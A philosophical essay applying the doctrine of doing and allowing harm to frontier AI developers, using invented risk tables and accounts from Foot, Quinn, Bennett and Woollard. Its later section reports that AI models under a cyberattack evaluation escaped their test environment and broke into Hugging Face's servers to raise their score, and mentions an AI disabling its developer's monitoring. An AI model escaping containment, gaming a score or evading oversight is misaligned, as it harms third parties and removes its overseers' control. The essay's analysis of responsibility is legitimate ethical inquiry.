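# Doing and Allowing Harm: Is Building Dangerous AI Worse Than Letting Others Build It?

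## The question and the argument that raises it

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A man who drowns someone does harm, while a man who watches a stranger drown when he could have saved him allows harm. Either man may have behaved appallingly, but according to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out, if there is no moral difference between the two, nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians wherever that would minimise the deaths in a war, and there ought to be an outcry over the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles.

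The doctrine now bears on several companies that build artificial intelligence their own leaders describe as a possible danger to humanity. At least one of them defends this by arguing that the danger would be greater if it stayed out. Suppose the company is right, or that its participation doesn't change the danger. Is it worse to build the dangerous thing than to let someone else build it? And could building it be wrong even if it made everyone safer?

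### What the developers say

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today's systems write, program and do research, and they increasingly operate computers without a person directing each step. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the money and chips to train them.

Anthropic has described its own position most directly. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a document dated January 2026 that sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, the company admits to a "peculiar position". It believes that AI may rank among the most dangerous technologies humans have ever made, and it makes AI. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the reasoning goes, then it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than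 to leave the place to developers who care less. (Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote significant parts of the document, joined the company after publicly weighing the case against doing so.)

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the details of this argument twice in the autumn of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) lists the risks as loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that the whole industry go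 more slowly, rather than that Anthropic stop. Not building, he wrote, deprives humanity of the benefits or simply leaves AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast is reckless.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) returned to the question of why the company should exist. He rejected the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. He argues that a company that trains its models carefully, publishes its safety methods and argues for regulation can therefore make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as his example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned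 down. After a few such messages, he reports, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

OpenAI's leaders have been similarly blunt about the danger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, opens *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) with the night in 2023 when he and a colleague realized they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Later in the piece, he writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed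 for much longer, as Mint reports in *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend.

OpenAI's reason for carrying on is less clear. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reduces the remaining case for scaling to one point, that defenders will need powerful AI against other people's powerful AI. Altman warned the Security Council about a line of thought close to Anthropic's, saying that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with the technology "can use that belief to justify almost anything else".

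There is less evidence about Google DeepMind's reasons for building AI. In 2023 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the same one-sentence public statement as Altman and Amodei, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Hassabis also backed Amodei's proposal to slow down. Neither of these explains why DeepMind builds AI.

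Not everyone inside the companies accepts the bet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Anthropic also speaks of a bet, but Coxon specifies whose lives are at risk.

### The risk-reduction argument

Call a company that builds advanced AI while believing it could be catastrophic, and that does so in order to make the outcome safer, a safety-motivated developer. The case for such a company can be laid out like this:

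1. If the safety-motivated developer stays out, others will build frontier AI anyway.
2. It will build more carefully than the developers whose place it takes.
3. Its example, its published methods and its lobbying will make the remaining developers more careful too.
4. These gains outweigh whatever danger it adds, for instance by speeding up the competition.
5. So the total risk of catastrophe is lower if it builds than if it abstains.
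6. It is right to choose the option with the lower total risk of catastrophe.
7. So it is right for the safety-motivated developer to build.

Anthropic has not published the argument in this form. The constitution relies on premises 1 and 2, reasoning that someone will be at the frontier, so it is better for Anthropic to be there than others. Amodei puts more weight on 3. He says that the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He also concedes the difficulty behind 4, that a company at the frontier can do more to pull the others upward but also speeds up the field by being there. His reasons for building also include the benefits of AI, which the argument leaves out.

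Premise 1 sets the baseline risk. If nobody else would build dangerous AI, abstaining would bring the risk to zero, and a developer who built it would be adding all of the danger. Even people who addressed the same UN session disagree about how firmly the premise holds. Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'* reports Altman saying that companies had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further, saying that the race "is not a law of nature" and telling governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in it.

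Premises 1 to 5 are factual claims and forecasts. Premise 6 is the only moral premise, and a reader may overlook it because it looks harmless. Someone who raises the objection from doing and allowing harm can accept premises 1 to 5 and still deny premise 6.

### Consequentialism, deontology and constraints

A consequentialist would naturally accept premise 6. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no alternative has better consequences. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual version compares the expected value of each act, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A death that a company causes counts the same in this calculation as a death that it fails to prevent. This is why consequentialists, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, hold that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, while their opponents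 almost universally disagree.

Most of those opponents are deontologists. Deontology is the family of moral theories that contain constraints. Its members generally care about consequences as well, and deny only that consequences settle everything. Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, gave a standard illustration. A judge knows that a riot will kill five innocent people unless he frames and kills one innocent man. Counting only the deaths, he should do it. Foot thought it would be wrong, and most people who hear the story agree with her. (A consequentialist can reply that courts which frame people have other bad effects, so that the numbers in the story are incomplete.)

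A constraint is a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when doing it would produce a better outcome. The judge's case shows how peculiar such a rule is. If he refuses, the rioters kill five people, so more innocent people are killed than if he had given in. The rule he follows must therefore be "do not kill innocent people", which applies to each agent's own acts, rather than "see to it that as few innocent people as possible get killed". Many deontologists also accept a threshold, an amount of harm at stake above which the constraint gives way. Someone who would not kill one person to save five might do it to save a million.

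### Two invented cases

Two hypothetical companies help separate the moral question from the forecasts. Firm A is a safety-motivated developer, and Firm B is a less careful one. If Firm A doesn't build, Firm B builds alone and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Firm A builds, the risk changes in one of two ways.

In the equal-risk case, Firm A's entry removes half of Firm B's risk and adds the same amount of its own, so the total stays the same. In the reduced-risk case, Firm A also makes Firm B a little more careful, so the total falls. The figures are percentage points of risk and are not based on measurements.

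| Catastrophe caused by | Firm A abstains | Firm A builds: equal-risk case | Firm A builds: reduced-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm B | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The columns add up because, in these hypothetical cases, at most one catastrophe happens, caused by either Firm A or Firm B. (Two independent 10% risks would combine to 19%, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.) The cases are also simpler than any real company's situation because the catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it, and Firm A's entry makes no other difference to anyone.

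A consequentialist is indifferent in the equal-risk case. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, roughly 8 billion people, both options carry an expected toll of 1.6 billion deaths, and nothing else distinguishes them. In the reduced-risk case, the expected toll falls to 1.36 billion if Firm A builds, which is 240 million fewer deaths. A consequentialist will strongly favour entry, and may even think it a duty.

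Someone who accepts a constraint against causing catastrophes reads the table differently. The constraint concerns what Firm A does, so the relevant row is Firm A's own, not the total at the bottom. In that row, the choice is between 0 and 10 in both cases. The constraint may therefore forbid Firm A to build in the reduced-risk case as well as the equal-risk case, unless a three-point reduction in total risk is enough to reach the constraint's threshold.

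Even if the doctrine of doing and allowing is weaker than a constraint, it can still count against Firm A's decision to build. As a rough model, suppose a harm that Firm A causes counts *w* times as much as one it fails to prevent. Abstaining then scores 20. Building scores 10*w* + 10 in the equal-risk case, which is worse than abstaining for any *w* above 1. In the reduced-risk case it scores 10*w* + 7, which is worse for any *w* above 1.3. With these invented numbers, entry would be wrong even if causing harm counted only about a third more than allowing it.

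### What the objection has to establish

None of this shows that the constraint applies to Firm A. To condemn Firm A for building in the reduced-risk case, the objector has to make good on each of these claims:

1. If Firm A's system causes a catastrophe, Firm A has done harm. It has not merely allowed harm, and it has not merely enabled harm, that is, removed a barrier or supplied a means so that a harm coming from elsewhere can happen.
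2. This remains true when other people's decisions come between the building and the catastrophe, as when a terrorist misuses the system.
3. Doing harm really does need more justification than allowing an equal harm.
4. Firm A cannot excuse itself by pointing out that Firm B would have built the technology anyway.
5. The constraint covers a mere chance of doing harm. A poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing still kills if the victim dies, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Firm A's chance of causing the catastrophe is 10%, and nine times out of ten it will have caused none.
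6. Firm A may not build even though doing so lowers a risk that everyone, including each person it endangers, already faces.
7. Neither people's consent, nor the benefits they would otherwise lose, nor the sheer number of lives at stake lifts the constraint.

The equal-risk case is easier for the objector, who can leave out claim 6 because Firm A's entry does not lower the risk. An objector who established every claim on the list would still have to answer the practical worry that if every careful developer obeys the constraint, only careless ones will be left to build. The companies in question have also been building for years, so deciding whether Firm A should enter does not yet settle what they should do about the danger they have added.

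## When building AI counts as doing harm

The simplest charge against Firm A, the safety-motivated developer in the two invented cases, involves no other wrongdoer. Firm A trains a system, runs it on its own computers and gives it a task. Nobody steals or misuses the system, but it goes about the task in a way that no one at the company wanted, and a catastrophe follows.

Most people would say that Firm A did harm. Firm A might reply that it merely failed to control something dangerous, which sounds more like allowing harm. To decide who is right, we need to know what distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, and philosophers have found that hard to say. On some accounts, the answer depends on what Firm B would have done.

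### Distinctions that are easy to mistake for this one

Several other distinctions often coincide with the one between doing and allowing harm, including whether the harm is intended, but examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that they are different. A driver who steers into one pedestrian to avoid killing a larger group has killed that pedestrian, even though he didn't want her dead. Someone who lets a child drown to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. So Firm A could still do harm, even though it doesn't intend a catastrophe and may have gone into business to prevent one.

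How hard a harm was to avoid also doesn't determine whether someone did it or allowed it. Not killing people is usually easier than saving them, but throwing a life preserver takes only a moment, while a person whose light vehicle has lost its brakes may have to cling to a tree to keep it from rolling into a pedestrian. Firm A might lose a great deal by staying out of the industry. Those losses could help justify building AI, but they wouldn't affect whether the firm was doing harm or allowing it.

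Firm A had only a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, but the probability of a harm doesn't determine whether someone does it or allows it. If you are the only person who can water a plant and you don't, you make its death certain while merely allowing it. Low odds may affect whether a constraint forbids an act beforehand, but once the catastrophe has happened, they don't change whether Firm A did the harm or allowed it.

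The distinction between action and inaction comes closest to matching the one between doing and allowing harm, and some philosophers treat the two as the same. Others argue that an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up does harm through inaction, or that a donor who calls her attorney to cancel a payment, letting a starving child die, allows harm through action. Both examples are controversial. If the donor merely allows the death, the enormous amount of activity involved in training a frontier model doesn't by itself prove that Firm A has done more than allow harm.

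Showing that Firm A caused the catastrophe is also not enough to show that it did harm, because allowing harm is one way of causing it. On the usual accounts of causation, your failure to water a plant causes its death if the plant would have lived had you watered it. The accounts below therefore have to distinguish between two ways of being causally relevant to a harm.

Instinct can also mislead here. According to the encyclopedia, Fiery Cushman and colleagues claimed in 2008, based on experiments, that people's moral judgement of behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. Someone who already distrusts AI companies may therefore be quicker than someone who admires Firm A's motives to say that the firm "did" the harm rather than "let it happen".

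### Imagining the agent away

One way to distinguish doing harm from allowing it is to consider what would have happened without the agent. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, a critic of the doctrine of doing and allowing, discusses a simple version of this test, in which an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. By this test, a man who holds someone's head under water does harm, because the victim would have lived without him, while a man who watches a non-swimmer drown allows harm, because the non-swimmer would have drowned anyway.

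In one of Kagan's counterexamples, a king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The brother refuses, and the younger man starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by the test the new king killed him. Intuitively, the new king only let him die. In another of Kagan's examples, a king stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She is better off overall because he exists, so by the test he hasn't harmed her, even though he stabbed her.

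In the reduced-risk case, Firm A could still be doing harm even though its existence improves everyone's chance of survival. As in the stabbing, an overall benefit doesn't cancel a particular injury. Fiona Woollard, a philosopher at the University of Southampton who has written a book-length defence of the doctrine, suggests in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that the test should be whether the particular harm would have occurred without the agent, rather than whether the victim would have been better off.

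Even with that repair, the test gives a strange answer about Firm A. Had Firm A never existed, Firm B would have built alone, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The test therefore implies an 80% chance that Firm A has done harm and a 20% chance that it has only allowed a catastrophe that its own system caused. The second figure is probably too low, since a failure by the more careful company is evidence that such systems are hard to control. Classifying Firm A's conduct would require knowing how Firm B's system would have behaved, which seems irrelevant to whether Firm A's system killed people. The test goes wrong in the same way for any killer with a back-up. Woollard traces the mistake to an assumption that a person who does harm must make the difference to whether it occurs.

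In his version of the test, Alan Donagan asks whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had existed but had "abstained from intervening in the course of nature", perhaps by being asleep or in a trance. Jonathan Bennett's counterexample is a man called Henry who feels a spasm coming on. Unless he suppresses it, his hand will jerk up and hit a button that sets off an alarm. Henry suppresses it. By Donagan's test, he has kept the alarm silent, but intuitively he has only refrained from setting it off.

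If Firm A had been in a trance for the past five years, it would never have trained its system, so by Donagan's test the catastrophe is Firm A's doing (unless Firm B would have caused it). But the answer depends on when the trance begins. Suppose that Firm A's staff keep a dangerous system in check through constant monitoring, much as Henry holds back his spasm, and one night they miss something. Had they all been asleep that night, the catastrophe would have happened anyway, so judged by that night alone, Firm A merely allowed it. By the same reasoning, a bomber who sleeps through the explosion merely allows it. The test gives a sensible answer only if it also covers the building and launching of the system.

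Kagan also considers a version that asks what would have happened if the agent had reacted differently in any way at all. This version eliminates the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If I watch Maude drown, and she would have lived had I reacted differently, I would count as having killed her.

### Starting a sequence and letting it run

Philippa Foot, who devised the example of the judge and the rioters, looked instead at the chain of events that leads to the harm. Woollard's survey illustrates the idea with a mountain rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when he sees a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If the rescuer stops to help, his two passengers will die, and most people think he may drive on. But suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and he can get through only by pushing it down the slope onto Charlie. Most people think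 he may not do that, even though one man dies and two live in both cases.

Foot distinguishes four ways of being related to such a sequence:

- An agent *initiates* a sequence by setting it going, as the rescuer does when he pushes the boulder.
- An agent *sustains* it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- An agent *enables* it by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it.
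- An agent *forbears to prevent* it by not taking a step that would have stopped it, as the rescuer does when he drives past.

Initiating or sustaining harm counts as doing it, while enabling harm or forbearing to prevent it counts as allowing it. Philosophers disagree about whether removing an obstacle always counts as allowing harm, but that disagreement doesn't affect Firm A's simple case.

Firm A might argue that the dangerous sequence was already under way, because other companies were racing to build advanced AI before it joined. A problem that Warren Quinn raised for Foot helps to answer this. A man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he leaves to save some friends instead, and the neighbour freezes. The man has merely allowed the death, yet it seems odd to say that a threat to the neighbour existed before he left. Woollard concludes that the distinction between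 doing and allowing depends on whether the sequence is independent of the agent in the right way, not on when it began. The rescuer who doesn't save Charlie allows harm whether the boulder is already rolling or starts hours later.

On that reading, the race does not excuse Firm A. Firm B's research, and any catastrophe it leads to, may be largely independent of Firm A. In the simple case, the catastrophe began with Firm A's training run, so Firm A initiated it. Even if we treat the whole AI race as a single sequence, Firm A would still be doing harm on Foot's view, because she held that keeping a sequence going starts a new stage of it and counts as doing harm too.

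Woollard objects that Foot's term "independent" needs explaining. It can't mean causally independent, because a harm that someone allows also depends on their behaviour. Charlie, for example, would have lived if the rescuer had stopped.

### Direct contributions and most ways of behaving

Quinn proposed that an agent does harm when his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm when his most direct contribution is an inaction. One contribution is more direct than another if the other helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first. The rescuer who drives past Charlie is acting, but his driving helps to explain the death only by explaining why he doesn't stop. His failure to stop is the more direct contribution, so he allows the death. Bennett objected that Quinn never gives a principled way to tell an action from an inaction. Pushing the boulder, for example, could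 also be described as failing to leave it where it is.

Under the definition, Firm A does harm even if it says that its real contribution was an omission, the failure to install a safeguard that would have worked. Building the system explains why there was a system doing damage, as well as why the safeguard was missing. If Firm A both did harm and allowed it, the omission doesn't improve its position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cite Sarah McGrath's argument that some behaviour is both, and add that such behaviour would not count as allowing for moral purposes.

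Bennett himself avoids the word "action" and instead considers everything the agent could have done at that moment. If only a minority of those options would have brought the harm about, the agent's relevance to it is positive, which is roughly what other people call doing. Otherwise it is negative. If I pour salt on a slug and it dies, my relevance is positive, because nearly anything else I might have done would have spared it. If it dies because I don't move it out of the path of a car, my relevance is negative, because nearly anything I might have done would have left it there. Bennett thought this difference had no moral importance in itself, which many readers have found shocking.

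Quinn's replies are known as the immobility cases. In the first, unless Henry moves, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's account Henry's relevance is positive if he stays still, though he seems merely to let Bill die. In the second, any movement will trigger a motion detector and kill Bill. Almost everything Henry could do is fatal, so waving an arm counts as negative, though it seems to be killing. Bennett answered that we have a crude habit of equating stillness with allowing, because we rarely encounter situations in which keeping still is almost the only way to bring something about. He gives the good example of a person who finds himself sitting on someone's chest and stays there until she suffocates, and who seems to have done more than allow her death.

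Firm A could have sold furniture, written tax software or never opened. Very few of its options include training a frontier model, so its relevance to the catastrophe looks positive. Firm B complicates matters again, because in some of the alternatives Firm B's system causes a catastrophe instead. The encyclopedia's notes describe a change by Woollard that solves this. Under the revised test, we ask whether most of the ways the agent could have behaved would have left the relevant fact about the agent true, rather than whether they would have led to the harm. Here the relevant fact is that Firm A trained and ran this system, and hardly any alternative would have left that true, whatever Firm B did.

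### Chains of substantial facts

Woollard tries to complete Foot's account with her own. Her 2023 article on driverless cars, *The New Trolley Problem*, gives a short version. An agent does harm when an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it can be part of a sequence rather than a background condition for it. Positive facts, about what is the case, are substantial, while negative facts, about what is not the case, usually aren't, unless they contradict something people take for granted.

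When the rescuer pushes the boulder, he is linked to Charlie's death by positive facts: he pushes it, it rolls, and it hits Charlie. When he drives past, his only link to the death is that his car was not in the boulder's way. That is a negative fact about his own property, so he merely allows harm. The actor who fails to appear does harm because audiences take it for granted that actors turn up. The absence of a barrier also counts as substantial if the barrier belonged to the victim, or if the victim had a claim to it that doesn't rest on need alone.

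The link between Firm A and the catastrophe seems to be of the first kind. The firm trains the system, and the system's actions kill people.

In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, Blair (2015) argues that her account gives the wrong answer when something surprising becomes normal. He imagines a war in which both sides have for years used bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air. If I set one off and people suffocate, my action is connected to their deaths through an absence of oxygen that no longer surprises anyone. Woollard's account would then seem to imply that I merely allowed them to die.

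This could matter for AI, where much of the damage might come through absences. Suppose Firm A's system shuts down a power grid and hospital patients die because their machines have no electricity. In a country with reliable power, everyone assumes the electricity will be there, so Firm A has killed the patients. In a country with daily blackouts, people don't assume this, and the same attack might count as merely allowing the deaths. Woollard may be able to reply that the patients had a claim to the hospital's electricity, which would make its absence substantial anyway. But I doubt this reply works in every case, and an account that relies on what people find normal will look less plausible as rogue behaviour by AI systems becomes more familiar.

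Blair also describes someone pushing a car, with its driver inside, down a slope towards a cliff. The rolling car sets off a landslide, which washes away a rock that would have stopped it. Because the driver dies partly through the rock's absence, the pusher might seem to have merely allowed the death. Woollard replied that the death would have depended on the push even if someone else had removed the rock. That reply also covers an AI system that disables its developer's monitoring before it does damage. Blair objected that a stabbed man dies because no blood reaches his brain, and his death would not have depended on the stabbing if something else had stopped the blood.

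### The verdicts

| Account | Question to ask | Firm A's system causes the catastrophe | Firm A abstains and Firm B's system causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence test (Kagan) | Would the harm have happened if the agent had never existed? | Doing, unless Firm B would have caused the same harm | Allowing |
| Abstention test (Donagan) | Would it have happened if the agent had not exercised agency? | The same, if the test covers training and launch | Allowing |
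| Foot | Did the agent start or sustain the sequence? | Doing | Allowing |
| Quinn | Is the agent's most direct contribution an action? | Doing | Allowing |
| Bennett | Would most other ways of behaving have avoided the harm? | Doing, unless Firm B would have caused the same harm; simply doing with Woollard's change | Allowing |
| Woollard | Does an unbroken chain of substantial facts lead from the agent to the harm? | Doing | Allowing |

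The last column assumes that Firm A could have prevented Firm B's catastrophe by entering the industry. If Firm A couldn't have prevented it, then Firm A did not allow the harm.

Where the accounts give unclear verdicts about Firm A, the cause is either Firm B's presence in the background or the choice of which moment to consider, and the tests concerned are known to handle these factors badly. I therefore think it is fairly safe to say that Firm A does harm rather than allows it in the simple case, and I am more confident of that than of any single account. Possibly none of the accounts captures the distinction. Kagan and Bennett argued that no analysis could both match ordinary judgements and pick out something that matters morally.

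### Systems that act against instructions

Firm A could also argue that it told the system not to do anything of the kind. This defence became relevant to a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident at Hugging Face had occurred during an evaluation of OpenAI's own models. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the purpose. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get a better score. OpenAI had set that goal, but its rules for the models' behaviour prohibited what they did to achieve it.

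Reports differ on how far OpenAI should have foreseen the escape. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* said the developers had not anticipated it. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company's own technical review showed it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs of its models breaking out of test environments. This matters a great deal to how much blame OpenAI deserves, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI did harm, just as the driver who never meant to kill the pedestrian still killed her.

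An AI system's disobedience alone also seems to make no difference to whether the company that built it did harm. A man who pushes a boulder down a hill while telling it to stop has still crushed whoever is at the bottom. The company's instruction can make the harm the system's doing instead of the company's only if the system is more like a person than a boulder.

Woollard's article takes up this question for driverless cars. She begins by observing that being struck by lightning doesn't infringe anyone's rights, because constraints against doing harm protect people from agents. A driverless car is neither quite an agent nor quite like the weather, and philosophers disagree about where it belongs. Brian Talbot and two colleagues put autonomous machines closer to natural disasters, arguing that they have no beliefs or desires to act on. Christian List thinks that some could have beliefs and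 desires in the sense that a company does, and that machines capable of moral responsibility are feasible.

People can do harm through objects, even without moving. In one of Quinn's examples, a train is carrying a man to rescue five people when he sees someone on the track. He could stop the train but doesn't, because stopping would make him too late to save the five. Quinn says the man kills that person, since he controls the train and intends it to keep going. Woollard thinks this explanation is too simple. If I watch a log roll towards my enemy and choose not to block it because I want him hurt, I control the outcome and intend it, but I have merely allowed the harm. And if my car skids towards a pedestrian and I'm too frightened to swerve, I do harm without intending anything. In her view, drivers count as doing what their cars do because convention treats the car as an extension of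 the driver's body.

No such convention exists yet for driverless cars. Woollard thinks that society could decide to treat some human as doing what the car does, or could treat the car as an agent in its own right. The facts may not settle which is correct. She rules out only applying no constraint at all. If a driverless car rushing a dying passenger to hospital meets a pedestrian trapped in the road, she thinks it must stop, as a human driver would have to. The simplest explanation is that driving on would be a kind of doing harm.

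I don't think this caution helps Firm A much. Woollard's hardest question concerns what a driverless car does once it is on the road. A frontier developer is also answerable for building the system and switching it on, and on Woollard's own chain-of-facts account those are positive steps leading to the harm. A convention that treated the system as a separate agent could interrupt the chain, but there is little reason to think it breaks without one.

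Control raises a similar difficulty. Woollard cites Sven Nyholm's view that if humans can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, the machine acts under their supervision and they are responsible for what it does. The Hugging Face models had escaped from where OpenAI meant to keep them, so perhaps this condition no longer held. But it would be strange if a company could count as allowing harm rather than doing it because it built something it controls less well.

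Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human, such as a driver, in the same situation. Their argument concerns what designers may justifiably do, and leaves open whether designers do the resulting harm or only allow it.

The legal arguments are similar. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, Weil writes, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained the person. US law doesn't treat AI systems as employees, so a claimant would have to show that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Weil proposes rules like those for people who keep wild animals. The comparison also fits Firm A, since anyone who lets a tiger loose in a street has harmed the people it mauls, even if the tiger ignores its trainer. Lotz (2026)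 reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group has sued on the more direct ground that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

Weil adds a qualification that a company might want to use. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. If the law gave AI systems duties of their own, OpenAI would probably be liable for models that pursued a benchmark score too ruthlessly, but not for a model that followed goals it had picked up by accident in training. This may be a sensible rule about liability, but it seems wrong as an account of who did the harm, because a developer's training process produces the system's goals, including the ones nobody wanted, whereas the nightclub did not make the bouncer jealous.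 CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's finding that the behaviour behind the break-in emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that it was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the word "rogue" is objectionable because it draws attention away from the design of the test environment and managers' decisions, and so helps the company defend itself. On Foot's, Quinn's and Woollard's accounts, the harmful sequence starts with those decisions. A developer who wants to deny this would do better to claim that its system is a genuine agent that makes its own choices, but the developer would then have to explain why it built and deployed such an agent.

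## Harm that passes through other people's decisions

A company can add to the danger from AI even if none of its own systems causes harm. For example, Firm A might publish a training method that Firm B uses to build a more powerful system than it could have built alone, and that system might cause a catastrophe. The table of invented cases would list the catastrophe in Firm B's row and leave out Firm A's contribution.

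Firm A played a part in the harm, but Firm B's managers chose to use the method and could have chosen not to. Philosophers have studied a related puzzle about people who remove something that was preventing a harm, mostly through examples involving nets, nooses and carts.

### Taking away a barrier

In a case from Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), a person leaps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a self-standing net underneath and runs off to other work. The falling person's enemy then takes the net away. The enemy didn't light the fire or push anyone, but it seems clear that he killed the person who jumped.

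In McMahan's fuller version of the story about the donor and her attorney, you have given your accountant full power of attorney and learn that, through a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away 10% of your income to save lives in a remote, impoverished village. You phone and tell him not to. Villagers die as a result, but you seem only to have let them die.

In a third example, from Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow, an innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trap door. The lever only takes away the floor, but nobody would say that the person who pulled it merely allowed a hanging. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that many guns work in much the same way, because pulling the trigger removes whatever was holding the firing mechanism back.

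The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four approaches to these cases. Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm because the agent acts, so they have to explain away the phone call to the accountant. Samuel Rickless counts every such removal as allowing harm. He thinks the enemy's malice misleads us, and that a passer-by who moved the net from under one falling person to catch five others would merely be allowing the one to die. He treats the gallows separately because the prisoner faced no threat until the lever moved.

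McMahan and Woollard judge each case separately. On McMahan's test, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs more from the agent to keep working or has not yet begun to work. Your phone call stopping the income allows harm, because you provided the income and it hadn't yet reached the village. The enemy who removes the net does harm, because he didn't provide it. The test has trouble with a hangman who owns the gallows. He provides the floor and has to go on providing it, so opening the trapdoor meets the conditions for allowing harm.

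Other philosophers put these cases in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved and considers it as serious as allowing harm, unless the thing the victim needed belonged to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources and thinks its moral status depends largely on who had a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm.

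### Enabling as a third category

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains that on Barry and Øverland's account, an agent does harm if she is relevant to it through something she did and a complete causal process runs from that action to the harm. If neither condition holds, she allows the harm. If she is relevant through an action but no complete causal process connects it to the harm, she enables it.

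A woman who pushes a cart downhill into a man does harm, because energy passes from her to the cart and from the cart to him. She also does harm if she pulls away a rock holding a parked cart in place, because this releases the cart's stored energy. But if the cart is already rolling and she removes a rock further down that would have stopped it, she only enables the injury. Barry and Øverland think that in this last case she should sacrifice more to protect the victim than a bystander should, but less than someone who pushed the cart. They reason that people who do harm have more control over whether their conduct makes others worse off.

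Woollard agrees that the category is useful but objects to the emphasis on energy. A registrar can marry a couple and a bank customer can donate money online. In each case an unbroken sequence leads from the act to the result without anything like a rolling cart. She also describes Bob, who drives away a car that would have shielded Victor from a boulder. Bob transfers no energy to the boulder, but she thinks he does harm to Victor because the car belonged to Victor.

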